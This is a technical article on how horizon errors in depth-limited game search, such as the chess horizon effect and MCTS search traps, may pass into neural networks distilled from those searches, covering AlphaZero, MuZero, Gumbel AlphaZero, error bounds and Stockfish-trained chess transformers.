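# Inherited blind spots when truncated lookahead is distilled into learned policies

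## How a limited search goes wrong and how a network is trained on it

Most programs for games such as chess and Go choose a move by lookahead search. The program tries out moves, replies and further replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards from those scores to a choice. No computer can follow every line of chess to the end of the game, so the search has to stop at some limit of depth, time or number of positions. This truncated lookahead makes mistakes of a recognisable kind. Since the 2010s, developers have also trained neural networks to reproduce what such searches find, so that the network can pick a good move in a single pass. This training is called distillation. If the search made a systematic mistake, the network may learn it too. The network would then have an inherited blind spot, a class of positions that it regularly misjudges because of a limit on the search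 it was trained to reproduce.

### Game trees and minimax

A game tree starts from the current position, called the root. Each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. One move by one player is a ply. If every position has w legal moves, a tree d plies deep has w^d final positions, called leaves. With ten legal moves per position, a tree six plies deep has a million leaves.

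At the leaves, the program applies an evaluation function, which assigns each position a number. In classical chess programs this function is a handwritten formula. Much of it counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen 9, and it also adjusts for factors such as king safety. Minimax then carries the numbers back up the tree. A position takes the highest value among its successors when the program is to move, and the lowest when the opponent is. If the leaf scores are right, the value at the root is what the program can secure against best play. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, traces this pairing of search and evaluation from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

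Nearly all such programs add alpha-beta pruning, which skips any branch that can no longer change the value at the root. In the best case it cuts the million leaves to about a thousand, so the program can search twice as deep with the same effort. Pruning gives the same answer as full minimax, including any errors. Programs that play against a clock also use iterative deepening. They search one ply deep, then two, then three, and play the best move found so far when time runs out. A time limit therefore also limits depth, but the depth reached varies from position to position.

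### The horizon effect

A search eight plies deep cannot detect a forced checkmate in five moves, so a program that relies on it will ignore the danger. *Which nodes to search?* (1999), David Eppstein's UC Irvine lecture notes, treats this as a normal consequence of searching to a fixed depth. The problem is worse when a loss is certain but the player can postpone it. Some lines then reach the loss within the search depth, others delay it until just beyond, and minimax picks one that delays it.

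Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named the "horizon effect" in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). Programmers had run into the effect since the 1950s, but Berliner was the first to work out its causes. He attributed it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search.

In one example position, material is level but White's queen is trapped, so Black can capture it whatever White plays. White's program searches 4 plies and counts material from White's side.

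| White's plan | Plies 1 to 4 | Score at ply 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Quiet move; Black takes the queen; two more quiet moves | −9 | −9 |
| Two pawn checks | Pawn check; Black takes the pawn; second pawn check; Black takes the pawn | −2 | −11 |

Black must answer each check immediately, so it cannot capture the queen yet. The pawn checks delay the capture until ply 6, after the search has stopped, and White's move at ply 5 changes nothing. Minimax therefore scores the checks at −2 and the alternative at −9. It chooses the checks, and White loses two pawns and then the queen anyway. The queen is still under attack on White's next turn, and if a third pawn can give check, minimax chooses that check for the same reason.

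Hyatt (2006), in *Re: What is horizon effect?*, a forum post by a veteran chess programmer, insists that the horizon effect is more than a lack of search depth. Every search misses things beyond its limit, but here the maximising step favours the lines that are wrongly scored as too good for White. The same kind of position therefore produces the same kind of bad move, and a network needs that regularity to learn anything.

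Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, a doctoral thesis that revises the earlier paper, distinguishes two forms. In the negative horizon effect, the program delays a loss that it cannot avoid, as with the queen. In Berliner's example, which Friedel (2020) replays in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Black's queenside pawns threaten a white bishop. A 3-ply search shows that retreating to b3 fails, because Black's pawn advances to c4 and traps the bishop. So the program chooses to give up a pawn with e5 before retreating, which puts the advance to c4 beyond the search depth. On the next turn it gives up a rook for a bishop, for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

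In the positive form, the program takes a gain too soon. In one of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn two steps from promotion, and a 3-ply search finds that pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it. White must then force mate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves would have guaranteed that the pawn became a queen, without letting Black trade the knight for it. That better line extends past the third ply, so the program chooses the worse one. Berliner attributed this case more to missing knowledge than to the tree search, because the program had no way to recognize that the pawn push could wait.

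### Quiescence search and extensions

Chess programs have long used a partial remedy called quiescence search, which continues past the horizon, considering only captures, until the position is calm enough to score. This keeps a program from counting a pawn as won when the main search stops one ply before the recapture, but it may not prevent White's blunder with the pawn checks.

In quiescence search, the side to move may decline every capture and "stand pat", which means accepting the evaluation function's score for the current position. Waldteufel (1998) explains in *Re: Question for Chess Programmers* that without this option, a player with only losing captures would have to make one, because the search skips quiet moves. Standing pat assumes that some harmless quiet move exists. In the example, it is White's turn after ply 4, and White stands pat at −2, so the search stops before Black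 can take the queen. The assumption is false here because no quiet move saves the queen. A 5-ply search would end on Black's turn, where quiescence search does find the capture. But White can give a third pawn check at ply 5, and the program then accepts −3, which still looks better than −9.

Berliner's bishop example differs because the move that traps the bishop is a quiet pawn advance, which a search of captures leaves out. Berliner also did not think that a deeper search would solve the problem. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 chess program already looked two plies further along any line it was about to prefer, which exposes threats that take one move to carry out but not those that take two or more.

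Extensions lengthen the search only in lines where delay is likely. A check extension adds a ply to a line for every check in it. In the example, the two checks extend the second plan from 4 plies to 6, so the search includes Black's capture of the queen at ply 6 and the score drops to −11. The program then chooses the quiet move. Hyatt considers exposing such delayed losses a more important purpose of check extensions than finding deep mates. Recapture extensions do the same for exchanges of pieces, which otherwise use up two plies.

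But a player can also delay without giving check. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Horizon Effect* reproduces a position Tony Marsland published in 1992, in which a white bishop on the long diagonal pins the black queen to the king. Black can push four pawns into the bishop's path, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them. An 8-ply search may end with four pawns lost and the queen apparently safe, and because none of these moves gives check, they don't trigger an extension.

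Singular extensions cover more of these cases. When one move in a position is much better than all the others, the program searches that move more deeply, whatever kind of move it is. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) described the technique and its use in ChipTest, the North American computer chess champion of 1987. The technique needs no chess-specific rules, because forced replies are identified from the search results. But every extension takes time, and a rule that extends too many moves makes the tree grow without end, so the search can never cover every delaying line.

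The severity of the problem depends on the search budget. Hyatt recalled that the effect was very common at the 4 or 5 plies of the 1970s and far less obvious at the depths programs reached later. Friedel gave a browser-based engine a thousandth of a second per move, and it still easily won a position that many programs of the early 1980s would have failed to win.

### Monte Carlo tree search and its traps

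Minimax did poorly at Go, where each position offers very many moves and nobody had a good evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which appeared in 2006, does not have to try every move. Plaat says he and generations of other researchers were brought up to believe that a program must do so, since a harmless-looking move may hide an attack.

MCTS grows its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the root and picks moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, estimates its value, and updates the averages for every move it made on the way. Early programs made the estimate by playing random moves to the end of the game. Later ones use a value network, a neural network that estimates the outcome of a position. When the simulation budget runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

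A selection rule decides where the simulations go. In the most common version, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), each simulation takes the move a with the highest value of

r(a)/n(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a))

where n(a) is the number of earlier visits to the move, r(a) the sum of their results, N the number of visits to the position, and c a constant. The left-hand term is the move's average result so far. The right-hand term is large for moves with few visits. Suppose that c is 1 and the position has had 100 visits. A move with 60 visits and an average of 0.55 scores about 0.83. A move with 5 visits and an average of 0.40 scores about 1.36, so the next simulation goes there. Given unlimited simulations, the averages converge on the minimax values.

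In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used a policy network to guide a search in the board game Hex. The network gives each possible move a probability, which is called the move's prior when a search uses it. The search adds a bonus of 100 · p(a)/(n(a) + 1) to each move's score, where p(a) is the prior and n(a) is the number of visits so far. After one visit each, a move with a prior of 0.5 has a bonus of 25 and a move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.05, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, but a move with a low prior may not get a second simulation for a long time.

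A 4-ply minimax search covers every line to ply 4 and nothing beyond it, whereas MCTS searches different lines to different depths. It may follow a promising line for twenty plies while visiting a reply at ply 2 only once or not at all.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, measured how often search traps occur in chess. They defined a search trap as the position after a blunder that gives the opponent a forced win. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before the blunder is enough to find a level-k trap. They examined positions at several points in 200 grandmaster games and in another 200 games in which a third of the moves were random. At ply 47, a player could fall into a shallow trap in roughly 12 per cent of the grandmaster positions and as many as 15 per cent of the semi-random ones. The researchers expected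 such traps to be very rare in Go, where total territory decides the game and play seldom ends abruptly.

They then let UCT examine as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. On their scale, −1 means a certain loss, so the move into the trap should score close to −1.

| Level of trap | Value UCT gave its best move | Value UCT gave the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
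| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, the values of a losing blunder and the preferred move differ by about a hundredth at most. Each row describes only one board, so this is weak evidence, but a harder test gave similar results. Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap, so every simulation passed through it, and allowed UCT ten times the effort of minimax. At level 3 the value fell quickly to −1. At level 5 it stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 UCT found the win in some runs and missed it in others. With a level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95 per cent of its time on positions beyond the seventh ply, which was deeper than it needed to search. Averaging also makes traps harder to detect. If one reply in thirty wins and the rest do nothing, the winning reply barely changes the average over the early simulations.

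Those experiments used no neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which combines MCTS with a network that supplies both priors and values. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion alpha-beta engine, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. MCTS can therefore play strong chess despite the traps. If the prior favours the winning reply, the search simulates it right away. But a reply with a prior near zero gets fewer simulations than it would under plain UCT, so the search can miss the same replies that the network does.

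### Training a network on a search

Searching thousands of positions for every move is slow. Distillation trains a network (the student) to approximate the result of the search (the teacher) in one pass. Each training example pairs a position with the teacher's output, which may be the move it chose or the share of simulations that each move received. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to that output. A policy network that then chooses moves without search is called a raw policy.

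Anthony and colleagues tried this in Hex, with a teacher that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 100,000 positions, the student failed to predict the teacher's move about 47 per cent of the time. Students that learned from each move's share of the simulations were about 50 Elo points stronger than students that learned only from the chosen move, although both kinds missed the teacher's move about equally often. When two moves are almost equally good, their shares are nearly equal, so training penalises the student only slightly for confusing them. After three more batches of 100,000 positions, the student played without search and won 87 of 162 games against its teacher. By contrast, in an earlier project by Guo and colleagues on Atari video games, a student trained on 800,000 moves from MCTS performed much worse than the search.

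Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in the same paper, turns distillation into a loop:

1. The current student plays games against itself, which supplies positions.
2. A search guided by that student works out a better policy for each position.
3. A new student trains on the results.
4. The new student guides the next search.

Progress depends on how much the search improves on the student and how closely the next student matches the search. The student's priors can make the search much stronger. In Hex, MCTS with these priors won 97 per cent of its games against plain MCTS, whereas doubling the simulations in plain MCTS gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. But the priors can also preserve a mistake, because a move that one search wrongly neglected gets a low prior in the next.

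AlphaZero is the best-known system built on such a loop. Its network starts from random weights and has two outputs, a probability for each move and an expected result. MCTS chooses the moves for both players in self-play games, and every position in those games provides two training targets. The policy target is the search's distribution over moves at that position, based on visit counts. The value target is the final result of the game (+1, 0 or −1). Training is continuous, and self-play always uses the latest network.

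The policy target therefore comes directly from a limited search. The value target is the final result of the game, which has no search horizon, although the same limited search chose the moves that led to it. In some systems, the value target depends less on the true outcome. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. In board games, MuZero runs 800 simulations per move and trains its value estimate on final results. In Atari games, its value target is the sum of the rewards from the next few steps and the search's estimate of the rest, so the search shapes both targets. MuZero's raw policy played the Atari games well, and the paper suggested that it had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". The same training data also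 contained any systematic errors the search made.

If a teacher with a 4-ply horizon recommends a pawn check in thousands of positions like the one with the trapped queen, the student may copy the error. It then gives pawn checks a high probability whenever the queen is in trouble, even though it does no searching and has no horizon to push the loss of the queen past. Alternatively, training may correct the error. The queen is still lost after the checks, so the results of those games lower the value of the positions that follow them, and later searches with the improved network stop recommending the checks.

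The student may also avoid the teacher's error but make one of its own. The Hex student chose a different move from its teacher's 47 per cent of the time, and a chess student may lose its queen simply because it fails to recognise that the queen is trapped. Such errors can look just like inherited ones. Counting the student's blunders will not distinguish the two without knowing what the teacher played in the same positions.

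## How a search error passes into the network, and how it can wash out

A search error can reach the student through the moves the search recommends, the values it assigns and the positions it steers games into. The most direct route is the policy target, which is each move's share of the simulations. A move the search overrates gets too high a target, and a move it never tries gets zero, however good it is.

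The value target passes on a search error when it includes the search's estimates. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style system that trains its value network mainly on game results but blends in a small share of the search's value. If a game reaches the maximum length, the system replaces the result with an estimate from one final search. Training only on game results avoids this, but the results can still confirm a mistake because the same network plays both sides. Suppose a move loses to a single quiet reply, and the network gives that reply a prior near zero. The opponent rarely plays it, so most games after the bad move end as if the move were sound.

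The search also determines which positions the student trains on. AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position. It picks the first few moves at random in proportion to their search visits, then always plays the most visited move. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that this leaves later positions poorly explored and that each game gives the value network only one noisy result. Their Go-Exploit starts many games from an archive of earlier positions. In Connect Four and 9x9 Go, it learned faster than AlphaZero over the same number of training steps. Braun's system starts about half of its games from archived positions and the rest after a short random opening.

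A student can therefore go wrong in positions that its teacher avoids. If the search never lets its queen get trapped, the training games contain no trapped queens, but the raw policy may still reach such a position when it plays alone. In *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) described a related mismatch in robot control, called actor divergence. A lookahead search collected the data, while the value function evaluated a network that would have acted differently. Such errors arise from how the teacher plays, but they are not inherited, because the teacher does not make them.

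### How visit counts change the prior

AlphaZero's search sends each simulation to the move with the highest value of

q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where q(a) is the move's average value so far, π(a) its prior, n(a) its visits, N the total number of visits to the position, and c a constant. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the resulting visit shares approximate the solution of a separate problem: find the policy with the highest expected value, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The solution is

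new probability of a = λ · π(a) / (α − q(a))

The weight λ equals c · √N divided by the sum of N and the number of legal moves. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the prior matters less as simulations accumulate. The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Frankston and Howard (2026) briefly explain where the formula comes from in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores even out over time. Setting every score equal to α and solving for each move's visit share gives the formula.

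For a position with three legal moves, searched with 800 simulations and c = 1.25, λ is 1.25 × 28.28 / 803, or about 0.044. With the search values in the table, α is about 0.541.

| Move | Prior | Search value | Training target | Target if C's value were 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.50 | 0.969 | 0.079 |
| B | 0.099 | 0.40 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.00018 | 0.913 |

Move C's target is less than a fifth of its prior. If the student copied the targets exactly and the next search returned the same values, the target would fall again, to about 0.00003. But if C actually wins by force and the search had measured its value as 1.0, its target would be 0.913, even with a prior of one in a thousand. The low prior is harmful because it keeps the search from measuring C at all.

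The 0.30 in the table is a placeholder for an untried move. It follows the board-game rule in *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), which divides the sum of the tried moves' values by one more than their number: (0.50 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.30. After 800 simulations, C's score is 0.30 + 1.25 × 0.001 × 28.28, or about 0.34, while A and B score about 0.54. C gets its first visit after about 27,400 simulations, or about 162,000 if untried moves start at zero.

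The formula gives every move some probability, but visits are whole numbers, so C's actual target after 800 simulations is exactly zero. Grill and colleagues identified this as a weakness of AlphaZero, since the target can improve only for moves that the search has tried at least once. The formula also responds immediately when the search finds late on that a move is good, whereas the move's visit share catches up only after many more visits.

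Grill and colleagues therefore built a version of MuZero that uses the formula in place of visit shares. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the new version scored much higher with 5 simulations per move, mainly because of its training target. With 50 simulations, the two versions scored almost the same, and changing the training target alone made no noticeable difference. Visit counts thus distort the policy target mostly when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves. These experiments measured game scores, so they do not show which moves the original version had neglected.

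### Making the search try neglected moves

AlphaZero's own remedy is root noise. During training, the search replaces each prior p(a) at the root with

(1 − ε) · p(a) + ε · d(a)

where d is a random set of probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and ε sets the strength of the noise. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the draw for the three moves is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Move C's prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.05, and C gets its first visit after roughly 40 simulations instead of 27,400. That visit replaces the placeholder of 0.30 with the value network's estimate. If the estimate is close to 1.0, C soon attracts most of the simulations. If the value network misjudges the position too, the visit achieves nothing.

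Noise at the root also does little to make the search explore a neglected reply deeper in the tree. It helps only if the game reaches the position where the opponent can play that reply, because that position then becomes the root of the next search. Trudeau and Bowling note that noise also slows learning, because it makes the system train on weaker play.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) adds that noise cannot guarantee an improvement, because it can make an optimal policy worse. It also shows that a search with few simulations can do worse than no search. In its example, three moves have true values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search has two simulations. The raw policy scores 0.2 on average, while a search that tries the two most probable moves and plays the better one always scores 0.

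Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, chooses the moves to try by a kind of lottery:

1. It draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior.
2. It tries the n moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing n different moves at random according to their priors.
3. It adds σ(q(a)) to each total, where q(a) is the value that the search found and σ is an increasing function. It plays the move with the highest sum.

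In the three-move example, the draw includes the winning move in about 49 per cent of searches, so the average score can rise from 0.2 to as much as 0.49. The proof that the method never lowers the expected value relies on using the same random numbers in steps 1 and 3. Without σ(q(a)), the move with the highest total would be a random draw from the prior. Adding that term can change the choice only to a move with an equal or higher value.

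When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the search eliminates moves in rounds, giving the surviving moves equal numbers of visits and then dropping the worse half. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled moves, it runs four rounds. In the new training target, each move's probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by the exponential of σ(q(a)). For an untried move, the raw policy's average value replaces q(a), so the move's probability no longer drops to zero just because the search did not try it.

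In 9x9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions matched the originals in full-size Go and chess. The search still rarely includes unlikely moves. If it draws two of the three moves in the earlier table, it includes C about once in a hundred searches.

The guarantee also requires the search to correctly evaluate the moves it tries. The Gumbel method therefore helps when the search neglects a move, but not when it misjudges one. In the trapped-queen example, the 4-ply search tries every move and still prefers the pawn checks, so the method would raise their probability.

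Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, tackle unreliable values by adjusting the size of each move's update. They multiply the prior by

exp(A(a) / η(a)), with η(a) = β · (τ² + s²(a)) / τ²

where A(a) is the move's estimated advantage over the policy's average, s²(a) is the variance of that estimate, and β and τ are constants. A move whose variance equals τ² gets half the exponent of an equally promising move with no variance. In a tree search, they assume that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of visits. In 9x9 Go, this version averaged 107.8 Elo points more than standard Gumbel AlphaZero over five training runs. With an additional network output that estimates the value of each move, the lead was 277 points.

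The derivation assumes errors average to zero and are independent across positions and moves. A horizon error violates both assumptions, because the search overrates the same kind of move every time. The overrated move also tends to collect the most visits, so the method would treat its value as the most certain.

### How later rounds can correct an error

Training on the consequences of a mistake can correct it without changing the search method. In the trapped-queen example, White usually loses the game after the pawn checks, so a value network that trains on the results learns to give a low value to the position after ply 4. The next 4-ply search still stops there, but the leaf score now reflects what usually follows.

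The pawn checks then lose their apparent advantage. The search may still prefer the quiet move only weakly, because White loses the queen either way and the two extra pawns don't always change the result. Correction also depends on an opponent that punishes the mistake. Capturing a queen is an obvious move, but the mistake of missing a deep trap can persist for many rounds if neither side's search ever tries the winning reply.

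Each round of training extends the effective horizon. Suppose each round trains the value network on the search's own scores, the search is exhaustive, and the training is perfect. After one round of 4-ply search, the network's values reflect everything up to 4 plies ahead. A second 4-ply search that uses this network to score its leaves covers everything up to 8 plies ahead, enough to include the loss of the queen at ply 6. After k rounds of h-ply search, the values are exact for every position in which the game must end within k × h plies. Final game results can carry information back faster, because they come directly from the end of the game, but they also reflect any later mistakes by either player.

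A fixed teacher does not improve in this way. If every target comes from a 4-ply search that counts material, the pawn checks score −2 in the first training example and in the millionth. More data or a larger student only makes the copy more faithful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if an evaluator gives the exact value of following some policy, looking ahead from it produces a policy at least as good as that policy in every position. A material count is not the value of any policy, so lookahead based on it has no such guarantee.

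### What the error bounds guarantee

Reinforcement learning theory sets limits on how much an evaluation error can cost. The usual setting has one agent collecting rewards, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full amount. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a value function is wrong by at most ε in any position. An agent that looks one step ahead then loses at most 2γε / (1 − γ) compared with optimal play. For an agent that looks H steps ahead, Sikchi and colleagues proved a limit of

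2 / (1 − γ^H) · [C + ε_p / 2 + γ^H · ε]

Here C covers errors in the agent's model of its environment, and ε_p is the loss from failing to find the best H-step plan. With C = 0, ε_p = 0, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit falls from 19.8 with one step of lookahead to 1.9 with 10 steps and 0.31 with 50. But when MCTS neglects a strong move, the loss counts toward ε_p, which the formula does not multiply by γ^H.

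*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about depth by treating one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation. The step lands close to the optimum only if the starting evaluator is already near enough to it. Longer lookahead widens the range of evaluators that are near enough.

Expert iteration repeats the lookahead many times. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes it as approximate policy iteration, in which a program alternates between estimating the value of its policy and improving the policy. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) analyses such a loop with an h-step search in each round. If the program updates its values using the search's results, the contribution of the initial error shrinks by a factor of γ^h per round,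 or γ^(kh) after k rounds. With γ at 0.99, ten rounds of 4-step search reduce it to 67 per cent of its original size, just as a single 40-step search would, and a hundred rounds reduce it to about 2 per cent.

Errors that recur in every round do not disappear. In the long run, the loss is at most

(2 · γ^h · ε + δ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^h))

where ε is now the error that each round of training adds to the values, and δ is the error of each search. This limit can be very loose. With γ at 0.99, h at 4, ε at 0.1 and a perfect search, it comes to about 488. If the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case.

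Efroni and colleagues also warn against a common shortcut, in which a program uses the h-step search only to choose moves. It then updates its values by following those moves for m steps and adding its old estimate for the position it reaches. Each round can multiply the error by as much as γ^m + γ^h. With γ at 0.99, m at 1 and h at 4, that factor is 1.95, so the error can nearly double. They construct a four-state example that reaches this maximum. The program can avoid the problem without extra computation by using the better values that the search has already computed for the positions one step ahead.

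In small grid-world experiments without added noise, the shortcut still converged but needed up to about ten times as much computation. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, might improve if it trained on the search's values. But AlphaGo Zero trained on final game results, which correspond to a very large m, so γ^m vanishes and the two methods no longer differ. The warning applies more to systems that combine a few observed steps with an old network estimate. MuZero's Atari targets use the search's estimate instead, which is closer to what the researchers recommend.

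Fitting a neural network to the values of some positions can also distort its values for others. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies this problem for linear value functions, which are simpler than neural networks. One of its bounds holds only if the factor by which fitting can magnify an error, multiplied by γ^(m+H−1), is below 1. If fitting can magnify errors fivefold and γ is 0.99, m and H must add up to at least 162 steps.

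None of these formulas gives a finite limit for a board game without discounting, where γ is 1. The argument that k rounds of search extend the horizon to k × h plies still holds there, but only if the search is exhaustive and the training is perfect.

### Scattered and shared errors

Imitation can also remove errors without further search, provided that the errors are scattered. Suppose a position has seven legal moves, and a group of teachers plays the best one 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and samples from them is wrong 60 per cent of the time, as often as its teachers, while a student that always plays the most probable move is never wrong in this position. But if the teachers instead play the same pawn check 60 per cent of the time, the second student always plays it and does worse than the average teacher.

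In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a student can surpass all its teachers in this way. They varied the sampling temperature. Lowering it concentrates the student's choices on its most probable moves, which works like a majority vote. In their idealised setting, a student that samples from its learned probabilities unchanged can never beat the best teacher. At a low enough temperature, it can beat a single teacher that sometimes plays a random move, or a group of teachers who each play well in different positions and randomly elsewhere.

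To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on only the written moves of human games from the chess site Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its cap, which they attributed to a lack of diversity in its training data. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where a low temperature made a large difference.

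The teachers in that experiment were people, whose blunders vary from player to player. A search with a fixed depth and evaluation function repeats its horizon errors, so a student that copies it has no correct majority to learn from. A time limit adds some variety because it lets the depth differ between searches. In positions like the one with the trapped queen, some searches would stop at ply 4 and return the pawn checks, while others would reach ply 6 and return the quiet move. If most searches reach ply 6, the quiet move becomes the student's most probable choice.

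## Chess networks trained on a time-limited engine's scores

Inherited blind spots are easiest to look for when a student copies a fixed search once, with no loop that could correct the copy. Several chess networks come close to this. Their method of adjusting an evaluation to match a search dates from the 1950s, although the early programs used a loop.

### Early programs that learned from their own searches

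*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that tuned its own evaluation function. Each time both sides had moved, the program searched ahead from the new position and shifted its score for the old position towards the score from that search. Samuel supplied the rules and a rough list of features that might matter, and after 8 to 10 hours of play the program was better at checkers than he was.

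In *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search*, Veness, Silver and colleagues (2009) identified two weaknesses in Samuel's method. It tied the evaluation to material rather than to the outcome of the game. Its target was also accurate only if both players had just moved well, since a blunder by the opponent made the earlier position look better than it was.

TreeStrap takes its targets from a single search of the current position and adjusts the evaluation of every position in the search tree, whereas earlier methods adjusted one position per search. This matters because a search examines many positions that seldom occur in games, and a wrong score for one of them can spread up the tree and change the move. Starting from random weights and playing only against itself, the chess program Meep reached 2157 Elo with TreeStrap and 1362 when it adjusted only the root position. On this scale, a lead of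 300 to 500 points means winning about 85 to 95 per cent of games.

Veness and colleagues tried to limit the horizon effect in the training targets. The training search extended checks by one ply and ended in a quiescence search that covered captures and escapes from check. TreeStrap also updated the evaluation function after every search, so the search that produced its targets kept improving.

### Fifty milliseconds of Stockfish

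Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a fixed teacher, Stockfish 16, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), originally titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish then scored every legal move in each position, searching for 50 milliseconds per move with no depth limit. Run one after another, the 15.3 billion searches would take about 24 years.

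They converted each score to a win percentage. Being a pawn ahead counts as about 59 per cent, and any forced mate counts as 100. The students were transformers, the type of network behind language models, with up to 270 million parameters. The researchers compared three training targets:

- **Action values:** the network predicts the win percentage for a position and a move, and plays the move with the highest prediction.
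- **State values:** the network predicts the win percentage for a position alone. To choose a move, it scores the position after each legal move and picks the worst one for the opponent.
- **Behavioural cloning:** the network predicts Stockfish's best move directly.

Small networks trained on a million games solved 83.3 per cent of a set of chess puzzles when they learned action values, 77.5 per cent when they learned state values and 65.7 per cent when they cloned the engine's moves. The gap between action values and state values came mostly from the amount of data, because a typical position has about 30 legal moves and so supplies about 30 action values but only one state value. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the two value networks were about equally strong, and both were roughly 250 Elo above the clone. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the clone is weaker because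 its training targets leave out the scores of the moves the engine didn't choose.

The main experiments used action values:

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
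| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The last two players use about the same total time. The teacher is 224 points weaker than ordinary Stockfish because it must spend 50 milliseconds on every move, including hopeless ones, while ordinary Stockfish spends most of its time on promising ones. The largest student reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there.

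### Whether the teacher shares the student's failures

The 10,000 puzzles had difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867, and a player had to find the entire solution. Stockfish, the teacher, did best at every level of difficulty. It missed about 20 puzzles overall, and the largest student missed about 460. Even if the student missed all 20 of the puzzles the teacher missed, it also missed about 440 that the teacher solved.

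That result, however, is weak evidence about how often the student inherits errors, because the teacher makes almost none on this test. Measuring inheritance requires positions that the 50-millisecond search gets wrong, and Ruoss and colleagues did not assemble such a set. They did describe several weaknesses in the student's games, each of which can be checked against the teacher.

The student cannot detect threefold repetition, the rule that a game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, because its input contains the current board but not the earlier moves. Stockfish receives the earlier moves during a game, so it does not have this problem. The researchers added a check that resets a move's win percentage to 50 if the move would complete a repetition, but the student still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

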